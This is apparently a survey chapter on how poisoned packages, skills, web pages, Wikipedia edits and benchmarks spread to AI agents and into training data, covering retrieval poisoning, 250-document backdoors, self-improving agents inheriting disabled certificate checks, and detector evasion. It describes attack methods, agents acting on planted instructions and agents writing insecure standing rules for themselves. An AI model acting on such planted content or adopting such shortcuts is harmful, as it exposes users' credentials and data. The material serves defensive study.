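These findings are reassuring about the activity that Wikimedia could trace, but they are weaker evidence about covert falsification. The investigation concentrated on one company's agents, and the foundation stresses that the activity was hard to attribute. An agent that used an ordinary account and a plausible source to change one date in an article would be much harder to find than agents that made millions of requests. TomWikiAssist did write articles for general readers, but it did so openly.

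The 2026 cases show that agents sometimes write to shared resources without being asked, and that other agents read and use what they find there. No attacker had compromised the agents, so Kong and colleagues' definition would exclude all of these cases. But their Wikipedia example remains hypothetical, because nobody has yet documented an agent covertly falsifying a widely used encyclopaedia.

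## How does one bad page or package reach many agents?

Outside of training, an AI agent takes in a malicious release or a false sentence when it installs a package or retrieves a page. Either way, a single release or sentence can reach agents whose operators have never heard of its author.

### Installation

Suppose an agent building a website installs a package for drawing charts. The package brings in several layers of dependencies, including a small component called `colours`. Neither the agent nor its operator chose `colours`, and probably neither knows it is there.

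Most projects accept a range of versions for a dependency, such as any release from 2.3 up to 3.0, so that they get bug fixes automatically. If an attacker publishes a malicious `colours` 2.3.1, the next installer that looks for the newest release in that range will fetch it.

If 20 packages depend directly on `colours`, and 20 others depend on each of those, the bad release reaches 20 + (20 × 20) = 420 packages. One more layer would add 8,000. Real totals are lower because the same package often appears in several branches. The count is also a poor guide to how many computers are affected, since one of the 420 packages may run on a million computers and another on none.

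One bad release could already reach many users when only people typed the install commands. A coding agent runs the same installer and gets the same bad release, but it may do so more often and with nobody watching.

### Malware that publishes itself

In May and June 2026, attackers used malware that spread from package to package on its own. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describes how it got into TanStack, a project that publishes JavaScript packages. On 10 May, an attacker opened a harmless-looking pull request that left altered files in a cache that the project's release process also used. Cline's shared cache had created a similar weakness. The next day, after maintainers merged unrelated work, the release process loaded the altered files and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes.

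The malware ran as soon as anyone installed one of these versions. It collected passwords and keys, looked up which other npm packages the victim maintained, and tried to republish those with a copy of itself inside. None of these steps required an AI agent. The malware could spread this way only through victims who maintained packages, and a victim who maintained ten could become the source of ten more infected packages.

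Investigators call this malware Mini Shai-Hulud. Its first wave compromised more than 170 packages, according to SC Media. A group called TeamPCP then released the toolkit publicly. Microsoft (2026) confirmed that on 1 June a variant named Miasma appeared in more than 90 versions of 32 Red Hat packages. Two days later, another variant hit 57 more packages in under two hours, Hartman (2026) reports in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*. Because anyone can now use the toolkit, investigators can't tell whether TeamPCP was behind the June attacks.

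Coding agents gave the Miasma worm extra chances to run. It got into 73 of Microsoft's GitHub repositories, which GitHub then disabled. Paganini (2026) writes in *Miasma Worm Compromises 73 Microsoft GitHub Repositories* that the worm spread through AI coding tools, and SC Media reports that it exploited configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor.

According to SC Media, the 170 packages in the first wave account for over 518 million downloads, a measure of their popularity rather than of how many computers ran the malware. Outside researchers spotted the infected TanStack versions within about 20 minutes. TanStack admits this was partly luck, because the malware had accidentally broken some of the project's tests.

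Victims have disclosed much less harm than the download figure might suggest. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' computers and stole a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had altered its software, but it replaced the certificates that prove its apps are genuine. The attack also hit Grafana Labs, where outside investigators found no tampering with the code it delivers to users. Both companies have security teams that looked for damage, but smaller victims may not have noticed the attack.

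### Registries of skills

Skills, the instruction files that spread the invented name react-codeshift, now have their own registries. An agent installs a skill like a package and then reads its text as it would read a page, so an attacker can do damage by including a sentence that tells the agent what to run.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 campaign in which an attacker copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool, together with its skills. By 5 July, the copies were collecting installs on skills.sh, a registry owned by Vercel. The skills were harmless until 11 July, when the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that steals passwords and keys. The skills kept the listings and install counts they had built up before the change.

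The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. An agent would open the setup guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip, and several skills led there indirectly. A person who read only the main file before installing would have found nothing wrong.

The same attacker put two malicious packages on PyPI that month. Researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious, and several appeared on the registry's trending list. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. One attacker's record is weak evidence, but it suggests that far fewer people check skills than packages.

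By then the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family of skills. Zenity Labs stresses that these are not unique users and that it doesn't know how many victims there were. One user may have installed several skills, some installs came before 11 July, and an agent that never opened the setup guide would not have seen the command. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* repeats the caveat about unique users, but the install count can't support the article's headline.

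The security company Koi counted 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub, a registry for OpenClaw agents. By 16 February 2026, the count had risen to 824 among more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. That is still a lot for a registry from which agents take instructions, though Koi decided what counted as malicious and offers a tool for screening skills.

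### Retrieval

An agent that searches the web gets back links, each with a snippet of text, and may open some of the pages. What it reads there can shape its answer or next action.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that agents' searches keep returning the same pages, even though users word their questions differently and an agent may turn each question into a dozen searches that nobody can predict. This makes the unpredictability less of an obstacle for someone who wants to mislead many agents.

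One study put 176 questions to three open deep-research agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Such agents run many searches and write a report with citations. The questions fell into 11 groups, including antivirus software, brunch in Detroit, dating apps, cryptocurrency and how to cancel an internet contract. Within each group, most were rewordings of the same few questions.

Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved were user-generated, meaning that members of the public can write them. Every system retrieved some of these pages for more than one question in at least 10 of the 11 groups of questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. Of the 181 recurring pages that STORM or Co-STORM used, 37 were used by both, so an edit to one of those 37 could mislead both systems.

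Reddit supplied 54% to 71% of the user-generated pages, while Wikipedia and four other sites together supplied less than 9%. The study is therefore mainly evidence about Reddit threads and consumer advice, although its abstract mentions Wikipedia alongside Reddit.

### Thirteen words

Zhang and colleagues then tested what an attacker could do with such a page. For each system and topic, they chose the user-generated page that the system had retrieved most often. Without posting anything online, they used software between the agent and the search engine to add about 13 words to the end of its snippet whenever the page appeared in the results.

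In one test, researchers added a line to a Reddit snippet to recommend Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant near Austin that doesn't exist. Co-STORM's report listed Sol Azteca alongside real restaurants, called it "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread.

The table gives the results when they altered one page per topic.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered page reached the agent | 61% | 76% | 57% |
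| Report cited the page | 61% | 55% | 34% |
| Report named the invented product or business | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Report named it, counting only runs where the page reached the agent | 51% | 49% | 38% |

Zhang and colleagues report, in both their abstract and the table, that agents retrieved the attacker's content in 57–76% of runs. Across all runs, 34–61% of reports cited the page and 22–37% named the invention. The abstract gives the citation rate as 38–51%, but that range comes from the table's bottom row, which shows the share of reports that named the invention when the page had reached the agent.

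This probably explains why Triedman gave a lower success rate, 20 to 40%, in an interview with Indicator, a publication about digital deception. That range fits the share of all reports that named the invention, but Indicator doesn't define success, so the match is a guess. Triedman also said an attacker could test the method for about two cents a run.

The attack's success depended heavily on the topic. When the altered page reached the agent, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, and an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0% to 30%. The researchers suggest that the models were more sceptical of an unknown currency. For weight-loss supplements, the attack had almost no suitable pages to alter, because the systems rarely returned to the same user-generated page.

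Agents that read whole pages were not much safer. This time the researchers added about 130 words to the end of three full Reddit threads per topic, and the addition made up at most 4% of the text the agent retrieved. When at least one of those threads reached the agent, 30% to 53% of reports still named the invention.

After an early draft became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said people were already trying this on them. The researchers then ran 460 more varied questions about supplements through Co-STORM. The altered text reached the agent in 21.5% of runs, and 10% of the reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

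These rates may not apply to the best current products. All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers couldn't attack OpenAI's or Google's deep-research products without putting false text on the real web, so they only counted how often those products cited user-generated pages. Such pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's product. The simulation also left out moderators, who might delete a planted comment before any search engine indexed it.

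### Filtering the pages

Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect the added text. One common filter discards text to which a language model assigns a low probability, because computer-optimised attacks often look garbled. But the added text was more fluent than ordinary posts, so the filter would have discarded ordinary posts and kept the advertisement. The best of three such methods scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

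Checking the finished report didn't work either. A report containing the invented claim was more similar to the clean report on the same question than two clean reports on the same topic were to each other. This test is weak because the clean pairs answered differently worded questions, but it makes sense that adding one sentence barely changes a report.

Refusing all user-generated pages blocks the attack and lowered the reports' measured quality only slightly. Co-STORM's average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and its average number of citations fell from 14.9 to 12.9. The researchers still describe the reports as degraded, and argue that the scoring mostly reflects how well the model writes and misses the value of first-hand advice. That may be right, especially for a question like how to cancel a contract, but their case for keeping these pages depends on that argument rather than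 on the scores.

### Salesforce's experiment

A fake restaurant can appear in a list alongside real ones, but a false answer to a question with only one right answer is harder to plant because it has to replace the true one. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tests this harder case. Salesforce sells AI agents and uses the results to promote its own protection for them.

Researchers had agents running two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, search a collection of documents to answer 641 difficult research questions. For each question, they had a model write a confident document supporting a particular wrong answer. When they put that document straight into the search results, the agents gave that answer about 80% of the time, and their accuracy fell from a little over 20% to nearly zero.

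The agents also searched less and reported more confidence. After reading the false document, they searched only for evidence to support the answer they already had. They often found none and gave that answer anyway.

The attack worked less often when the agent had to find the false document among more than 100,000 clean ones. In that test, the larger model gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. When the researchers replaced each tailored document with three others, each supporting a single fact from the question, the planted answer appeared 18.5% of the time.

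If the larger model believed the false document about as often in both set-ups, it must have found the document in roughly 29% of cases (0.229 ÷ 0.80), a figure Salesforce doesn't report. The attacker had the advantage of knowing the questions in advance. The agents also usually got the questions wrong without any interference, and an agent with no good answer of its own may be easier to persuade.

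### Why agents fail together

People often check one agent's answer by asking another, which works poorly if both have read the same page.

Take a yes-or-no question and three independent sources, each wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if exactly two sources are wrong or if all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

If three agents each take their answer from a separate, independent source that is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three take their answer from one page that is wrong 10% of the time, they always agree, and the majority is wrong 10% of the time. If they share a page on half the questions and use independent sources on the rest, the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time.

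If three agents each rely on a source that is wrong on one question in ten, an average of 0.3 agents will be wrong per question, whether they share a page or use independent sources. But all three will be wrong together on one question in ten if they share a page, compared with one in a thousand if their sources are independent. An operator who treats agreement as confirmation will be most confident when all three agents are wrong together.

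Using agents from different companies limits the spread of a bad page or package only if the agents also read different sources. The overlap between STORM and Co-STORM shows that separately designed systems can find the same Reddit thread. However, both used the same search service and the same model, so agents from competing companies might overlap less.

### Does the harm reach every agent?

Kong and colleagues wrote that a polluted source infects all the agents that depend on it. One way to test this is to write the reach as a product:

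agents affected = N × t × a

Here N is the number of agents that depend on the source, t is the chance that one of them takes in the bad item, and a is the chance that the agent then acts on it. Kong and colleagues' claim holds only if t and a are both 1.

For packages, fixed versions reduce t. Many projects keep a file that records the exact version of every dependency, and the installer fetches those versions until someone updates the file. GitLab notes that each affected TanStack package received two malicious versions, so a project fixed to any other version was safe. A waiting period also helps. OpenAI was introducing a setting that refuses newly published packages. It says the setting would have prevented the download on the two computers, which didn't have it yet. Researchers spotted the TanStack malware in about 20 minutes, so a one-day wait would have been enough.

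A flawed package may not affect every project that installs it, because a flaw in a function does nothing if the program never calls that function. Malware that runs during installation takes effect whether or not the program uses the package. Operators can block malware that relies on installation scripts by telling npm not to run them. This didn't stop a later Miasma campaign, in which Microsoft found that the malicious code ran when a program loaded the package. A project that installed the package but never loaded it would not have run that code.

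Competing sources can push a bad page out of the search results, as the clean documents often seem to have done in Salesforce's larger collection. They can also contradict the page once the agent has read it, but this works badly for recommendations, because a list of real restaurants doesn't contradict a page recommending an invented one.

The agent's own checks seem to be the least dependable limit on the spread. Four of the five models that the Radware and Technion researchers tested ignored every hidden instruction from GitHub, yet Salesforce's agents accepted claims they had tried and failed to confirm. The models and tests were different, but a plausible reason for the gap is that a false fact stands out less on a web page than an order addressed to an AI.

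Zhang and colleagues' results fit directly into the formula. If people ask Co-STORM 1,000 questions on topics like the ones in the main test, the attacker can expect about 1,000 × 0.606 × 0.506 = 307 reports that name the invention. For 1,000 questions like the supplement ones, the attacker can expect about 1,000 × 0.215 × 0.465 = 100. In both cases "acting" means only that the agent repeated the false claim. The study didn't test whether a reader or another agent would then buy the product.

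Nobody seems to have published the equivalent chances for a malicious package. Suppose 100,000 agents work on projects that depend on a package, 1% of them install its malicious version while it is available, and the malware runs in 90% of those cases. The malware would reach 900 agents, less than 1% of the total, but an attacker might need the credentials of only one.

With malware like Mini Shai-Hulud, N also grows during the attack, because each infected maintainer adds more packages, and the agents that depend on them, to the next round. The formula then gives the reach of a single round.

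## Can contamination pass into the models themselves?

An agent that installs a bad package or reads a false page brings the harm into its own work. If a developer trains a model on the same material, the harm could reach every agent that runs on the model, including agents that never go online. Experiments have shown that text planted in training data can change how a model behaves, but they have not shown that an agent's edit to a public site has changed a model people use.

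### From a page to a training set

A model's developer starts by collecting text. Much of it comes from crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. Some sites also publish complete copies of themselves, and anyone can download public code from GitHub. The developer then filters the text, typically with simple rules and small models that discard spam and garbled text. Next, software removes duplicates, so that a text posted on a thousand sites doesn't count a thousand times. The model trains on what is left. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

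These steps can remove some contamination by accident. A filter would probably discard a page of gibberish. Many of the 237 repositories that contained the invented name react-codeshift held the same file, so removing duplicates should leave far fewer of them. But the false sentence about cracks in the bridge looks like any other sentence, so neither step is likely to catch it.

The developer works from a copy. Suppose an agent adds the sentence about the cracks at 9:00, Wikipedia copies the article at 9:10, and an editor reverts the sentence at 9:15. The article was wrong for 15 minutes, but the copy will still contain the error a year later, and so will any training set built from it then.

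### Edits timed for the copy

An attacker can exploit this delay deliberately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how often it would succeed on Wikipedia. At the time, English Wikipedia made a copy of itself on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs shared the job, each going through its articles in a fixed order, and the whole process took nearly a day. Because the pace hardly changed from one copy to the next, an attacker could predict when it would reach a particular article:

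predicted time ≈ start of this copy + (time the article was copied last time − start of last copy)

If the last copy of Wikipedia reached the bridge article five hours after copying began, the next one probably would too. Wikipedia didn't publish the time at which it copied each article, so the researchers estimated it from which edits the copy included. They concluded that an attacker aiming to make an edit just before an article was copied could, on average, time it to within an hour. About 32% of reverts took longer than an hour.

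A malicious edit fails if it is made after Wikipedia is copied or if someone reverts it before then. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, allowing for both, 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the copy. They used only past records and did not edit Wikipedia themselves. The true rate could be lower, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals, or higher, because an attacker could try the same article repeatedly.

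Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets because copying them was quicker and more predictable. Attacks succeeded more often in 22 of 35 other languages than in English. The median success rate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

These figures describe Wikipedia in 2021 and 2022, so they aren't a current estimate. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order over 24 hours, which they calculated would protect 89.5% of them from such an edit. They also suggested holding each copy for a day so that trusted editors' corrections could be added before release. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to how Wikimedia made the copies. English Wikipedia's newer rules on AI text don't solve this problem, because a well-timed edit only has to last a few minutes.

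Estimates of how much bad text an attacker needs have changed since 2023, when researchers usually expressed the amount as a share of the training data. On that view, larger models would be safer, because an attacker would need to plant more text as the training set grew.

### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random word fragments. They wanted the model to write normally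 until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned text made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Attacks with 100 documents failed.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. The other involved fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller set of examples, and the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

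An agent could write 250 different documents in an afternoon. At Carlini and colleagues' rate, getting all 250 into a copy of English Wikipedia would take about 250 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 3,850 timed edits, which editors would be likely to notice. Putting the documents on ordinary websites and waiting for crawlers would be easier, but the attacker couldn't be sure that developers would collect them or that they would get past the filters. Souly and colleagues avoided both problems by placing the documents directly in the training data.

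The planted behaviour, writing gibberish, was also narrow, conspicuous and mostly harmless. A backdoor that makes a coding agent write a subtle security hole might need more examples, but the researchers didn't test one. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted at this stage survives realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on that question inconclusive. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German. The leading models of 2026 probably have far more than 13 billion parameters, and the pattern may not hold for them.

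False facts are a different problem from triggers because other training documents may contradict them. The clean documents presumably contained little that conflicted with the trigger, so adding more of them didn't weaken what the model had learned about it. But thousands of pages give the correct date of a famous battle, so 250 documents might not be enough to teach a model a false one. Almost no pages would contradict a false claim about an obscure bridge, so it might need far fewer.

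### Thompson's compiler

An agent can also inherit a flaw without any change to its model, through the tools and instructions that an earlier version of the agent wrote. The idea comes from "Reflections on Trusting Trust", a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. He showed how a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into a form a computer can run, could pass on a backdoor that doesn't appear in anyone's source code.

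The attacker makes two changes to the compiler's source. The first makes the compiler add a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords at login. The second makes it add both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker builds this compiler once and then deletes both changes from the source. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong. But people need an existing compiler to build the next one, and if they use the altered compiler, it adds both changes to the new one.

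Thompson concluded that you can't fully trust code unless you wrote all of it yourself. Coding agents raise a similar problem because some of them now help write their own successors. Claude Code, for example, has written much of the code for its later versions, though people review the changes.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tested three research systems that improve themselves: the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. Each system attempts a benchmark (a set of automatically scored test tasks), looks at where it failed, changes its own tools or instructions, and tries again. The underlying language model stays the same. The attacker controls only the benchmark, for instance by publishing one that other people download.

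The main benchmark had five tasks that involved fetching a page over HTTPS, the secure version of the web's protocol. Normally, a program checks the server's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right site. If it skips the check, someone who can intercept the connection can pose as the site and read or alter the data. All the test servers used certificates that no recognised authority had issued, so an agent could pass only by switching the check off. The clean version was identical except that its certificates were valid.

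The researchers then gave the evolved agents ten new tasks, three times each, on ordinary sites with valid certificates, so the agents had no reason to switch off the certificate check. The table shows how many of their solutions switched it off anyway.

| System | Model | After poisoned benchmark | After clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, modified | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| DGM, modified | Qwen3.5-397B | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
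| DGM, modified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 60 | Not reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 | Not reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The clean runs show that the flaw came from the benchmark, not from the models' ordinary habits. Each set of 30 solutions came from a single evolved agent that used the same tool or instruction every time, which makes the all-or-nothing results less surprising. The table covers only one or two evolutions per condition.

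Agents inherited different things in different systems. With Qwen, the DGM wrote itself a tool that supplied code for fetching pages with the certificate check switched off, and later versions kept using the tool. SICA and Hyperagents wrote themselves standing instructions. Some sounded conditional, such as advice to allow for untrusted certificates "when needed", but the agents applied them everywhere.

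SICA's three AI reviewers assess each proposed change, and they let these instructions through. In the runs with Qwen, all three endorsed making the change universal. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent called the instruction a security "anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the reviewers only asked for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed.

The DGM results are weaker evidence for the attack because the researchers had to change DGM's prompt to encourage reusable code, which a real attacker couldn't have done. With the original prompt, which directs DGM to look for general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks, it never wrote the kind of tool the attack needs in early trials. The attack didn't require a change like this for SICA or Hyperagents.

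The flaw also appeared in tasks where fetching a page was only a small part of the job, such as installing a package or looking up a city's coordinates. The seven contaminated agents skipped the check in 101 of 105 solutions when the task mentioned HTTPS in words, and in 92 of 105 when HTTPS appeared only in the web address. The original agents never skipped it.

Roesner and Kohno then let one contaminated agent from each system keep evolving on other benchmarks. After more rounds on the clean version, at least 28 of 30 solutions still had the flaw. A general security benchmark with a certificate task added did hardly any better. The researchers also designed a benchmark specifically to penalise the flaw, which they could do only because they knew what it was. This reduced the number of flawed solutions to 8 of 30 for the DGM and to zero for the other two systems, but only Hyperagents deleted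 the bad instruction.

The contamination lasted because nothing gave the agents a reason to remove the bad instruction, whereas the compiler in Thompson's attack actively puts its backdoor back. The instruction was in plain text, and Roesner and Kohno say standard security tools could easily detect this flaw, though a more careful attacker might hide it better. Because the model itself hadn't changed, an operator who kept the original agent could go back to it.

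The researchers also chose the flaw that worked best. They started with five kinds and dropped most of them after early trials. An attempt to plant a custom backdoor mostly failed because the models treated it as a quirk of one project. Switching off a certificate check, by contrast, is a common shortcut that models already know. In a later benchmark that taught agents to skip the signature check on data often used for logins, the agents produced flawed solutions in 15 to 43 of 48 cases, depending on the system.

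All the tasks in the main benchmark pushed towards the flaw. A real attacker would probably hide a few bad tasks among many good ones, and this study does not show whether that would work. Sonnet 4.5 dates from late 2025, and newer models may be more careful, though a stronger model under pressure to score well might also find the shortcut faster.

Benchmarks are shared resources too, and agents can write them. Claude Code wrote the code for all of these poisoned benchmarks, under Roesner's direction.

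### Model collapse

Models can also get worse by training on machine-written text that nobody has tampered with. Shumailov and colleagues called this "model collapse" in Nature in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, and after several rounds the output was repetitive and often made no sense.

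Suppose one page in 1,000 contains a rare word, and a model that has perfectly learned this frequency writes 1,000 pages. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a model trained only on those pages has no examples of the word to learn from, and neither do its successors.

This result depends on throwing away the human text after each round. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data, the models got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers normally add new data to what they already have. They worked out what happens in a simple statistical model, where e is the error in the first generation and n is the number of generations:

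replacing the data each time: error = n × e

keeping all earlier data: error ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e

After ten generations, the error is 10e if each new dataset replaces the last, but at most 1.55e if the developer keeps everything. In the second case it never exceeds about 1.65e. Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern. The old copies that preserve reverted errors are useful here because they also preserve writing from before language models were common.

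Keeping human text in the training data can restore rare words, but it doesn't protect a model from planted errors in the same way. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor worked just as well however much clean text surrounded it, so a developer who has solved model collapse may still have a poisoned model.

### Small-language Wikipedias

Both problems could be worse in languages with little text online. In September 2025, MIT Technology Review described a possible loop in which people fill a small Wikipedia with poor machine translations, developers train translation models on those pages, and people use the new models to write more pages. The article's main example was Greenlandic.

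The first step, in which poor machine-generated text enters an encyclopaedia, is well documented. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee explains the decision to close that edition. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Machine translation had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. Volunteers on four other editions, all in African languages, told MIT Technology Review they estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

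Projects that check AI translations give some idea of what goes wrong when nobody does. OKA, an organisation that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles, studied 119 articles in ten language pairs. Its founder reports in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), on Wikimedia's community blog Diff, that translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publishing it. About three quarters of their corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and 5% to 6% of the errors changed the meaning. Text from a model trained on very little Greenlandic would presumably need more correction.

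Small wikis often don't have people to do this. *Small wikis in the age of AI* (Diff, 2026), written by someone who builds tools for such wikis, reports that Gujarati Wikipedia had 84 active editors and three administrators for about 30,800 articles in May 2026. It also points out that on many small wikis an article is the only reference work in the language, so readers who doubt it have no other to check it against.

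There is also good evidence that such text gets into collections developers use. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) cites earlier research finding that machine translation accounts for a high share of web text, especially in smaller languages. Developers have fewer alternatives in those languages. In a 2026 release of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, English made up about 40.6% of the pages whose language could be identified and Assamese 0.0046%, according to Mint's *Can AI Translate Languages the Internet Has Barely Learned?*. Carlini and colleagues noted that multilingual training sets tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones. Google trained one version of its BERT model entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages.

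The claim that a translation model learns particular mistakes from these pages is mostly inference. Diff's *The First Step Toward Ethical AI Edit* (2026) describes a workshop where the chatbot Grok translated a passage into Seediq, an Indigenous language of Taiwan, after organisers told it to refer to Seediq Wikipedia. The result was mostly understandable but mixed features of different dialects. The mixing could have come from the pages, Grok's training or a request that didn't specify a dialect, and the organisers say they can't be sure. If Grok was reading the pages as it answered, this was retrieval rather than training.

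Machine-translated text can also help. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* cites studies in which adding translated text improved models for languages with little data. For these languages, some flawed text may be better than almost none, at least if people have removed the worst of it. On Indian-language Wikipedias, articles made with Wikimedia's translation tool, which has an editor check each draft, are deleted less often than articles written from scratch. That is encouraging, but where there are few editors, the deletion rate may be low partly because bad articles go unnoticed.

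None of these sources traces a single error from a model's output into training data and then into another model's output. A researcher could test for this by training two translation models on otherwise identical data, one with the machine-translated Wikipedia pages and one without, and checking whether mistakes from those pages appear only in the first model's translations. Closing the Greenlandic edition would stop new pages from appearing there, but developers would still have any pages they had already copied.

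## How is contamination found and removed?

Correcting a page doesn't fix a model already trained on it, so finding errors early matters. Nearly every check compares new content with something else, such as known malware, the previous version, the project's own rules or a cited source. These checks miss contamination that looks normal in that comparison.

### Scanning new packages

Scanners search newly uploaded packages for features common in malware, such as code that reads password files, contacts an unfamiliar server or disguises its own text. Some also run the package to see what it does. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) reports that one of the 15 real systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's package was a security company's malware scanner.

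There is too much new software for people to read it all. Nextron Systems' *From 114,000 OSS Artifacts to 100 Analyst Reviews a Day* (2026) describes how one security company filters it. Its rule-based scanner passes about 4,600 of each day's 114,000 new packages and extensions to a language model, and people review about 100. A malicious package that matches none of the scanner's rules never reaches a human reviewer.

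Attackers can rewrite their code to get past such rules. For example, they can load the same Python component in several ways, or encode a web address that the program decodes as it runs. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, used rewrites like these to hide malware from several leading detectors and succeeded 87% of the time. Training their own detector on disguised packages made it 2.5 times as robust, though slightly worse at finding undisguised ones. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) reports that machine-learning detectors get worse over time. Some malware survives for years. *CHASE* (2026) cites a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads.

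### Comparing versions

When an attacker hijacks an established package, a checker can compare the new release with the last one and read only what changed. Wyss, Tassio and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*. They stripped out comments and repeated code, which left about 5% of the original text, and asked a language model whether the update was malicious. GPT-4o, the best of the three models they tested, flagged all 209 malicious samples and only 8 of 2,000 ordinary updates.

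The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had used 100 of the 209 samples to train the program that turned the model's written answer into a verdict, and 163 of the samples seem to come from a single campaign. The researchers also fooled GPT-4o by spelling out a suspicious address a letter or two at a time, passing functions through a chain of variables and scattering the malicious code across a large update. Notes telling the models to call the update benign didn't work, because the models treated them as a sign of malice.

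Wyss and colleagues ran GPT-4o on live updates to npm's most popular packages for nearly three months. It flagged seven of 7,661 updates. Three were false alarms. The other four were versions of a video downloader that contained hidden code, but the researchers found nothing explicitly malicious in them. The trial suggests that the model raises few enough alarms for people to check, but it doesn't show that the model would catch a live attack.

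A checker can also compare the package registry with the code repository. Willison noticed that malicious versions of two popular packages, Axios and LiteLLM, had no matching release on GitHub. A missing release is a useful sign that someone has stolen a publishing token, but the comparison won't reveal a flaw that the maintainers merged and released themselves.

### Reviewing changes

The mistaken "or" that lets anyone delete another user's documents would probably pass all these checks. To catch it, a reviewer has to know what the rule should be, and the evidence for that may be in a file the pull request doesn't change.

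*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers that block a dangerous change have found the actual danger. In one real case, a missing ownership check let users of one project access another project's data. A reviewer blocked the change, but only because of how the change displayed secrets, so fixing the reported problem would have left the data exposed.

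CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, blocked 10 of 12 such changes but correctly explained the flaw in only 4. The researchers' own tool, PRGuard, correctly explained 10, but it had an unfair advantage because it had originally found all 12 flaws. In another test, on 14 changes that lacked a necessary check, both tools blocked 9, and PRGuard identified three times as many of the flaws as CodeRabbit.

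AI review does better against deliberate malware, according to its makers. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reports that its AI reviewer wrongly flags 0.03% of pull requests and caught every malicious commit linked to known npm attacks in the company's own dataset. Datadog Security Labs' *TeamPCP hitting supply chains, AI agents leveling up* adds that the reviewer flagged a real malicious pull request within seconds.

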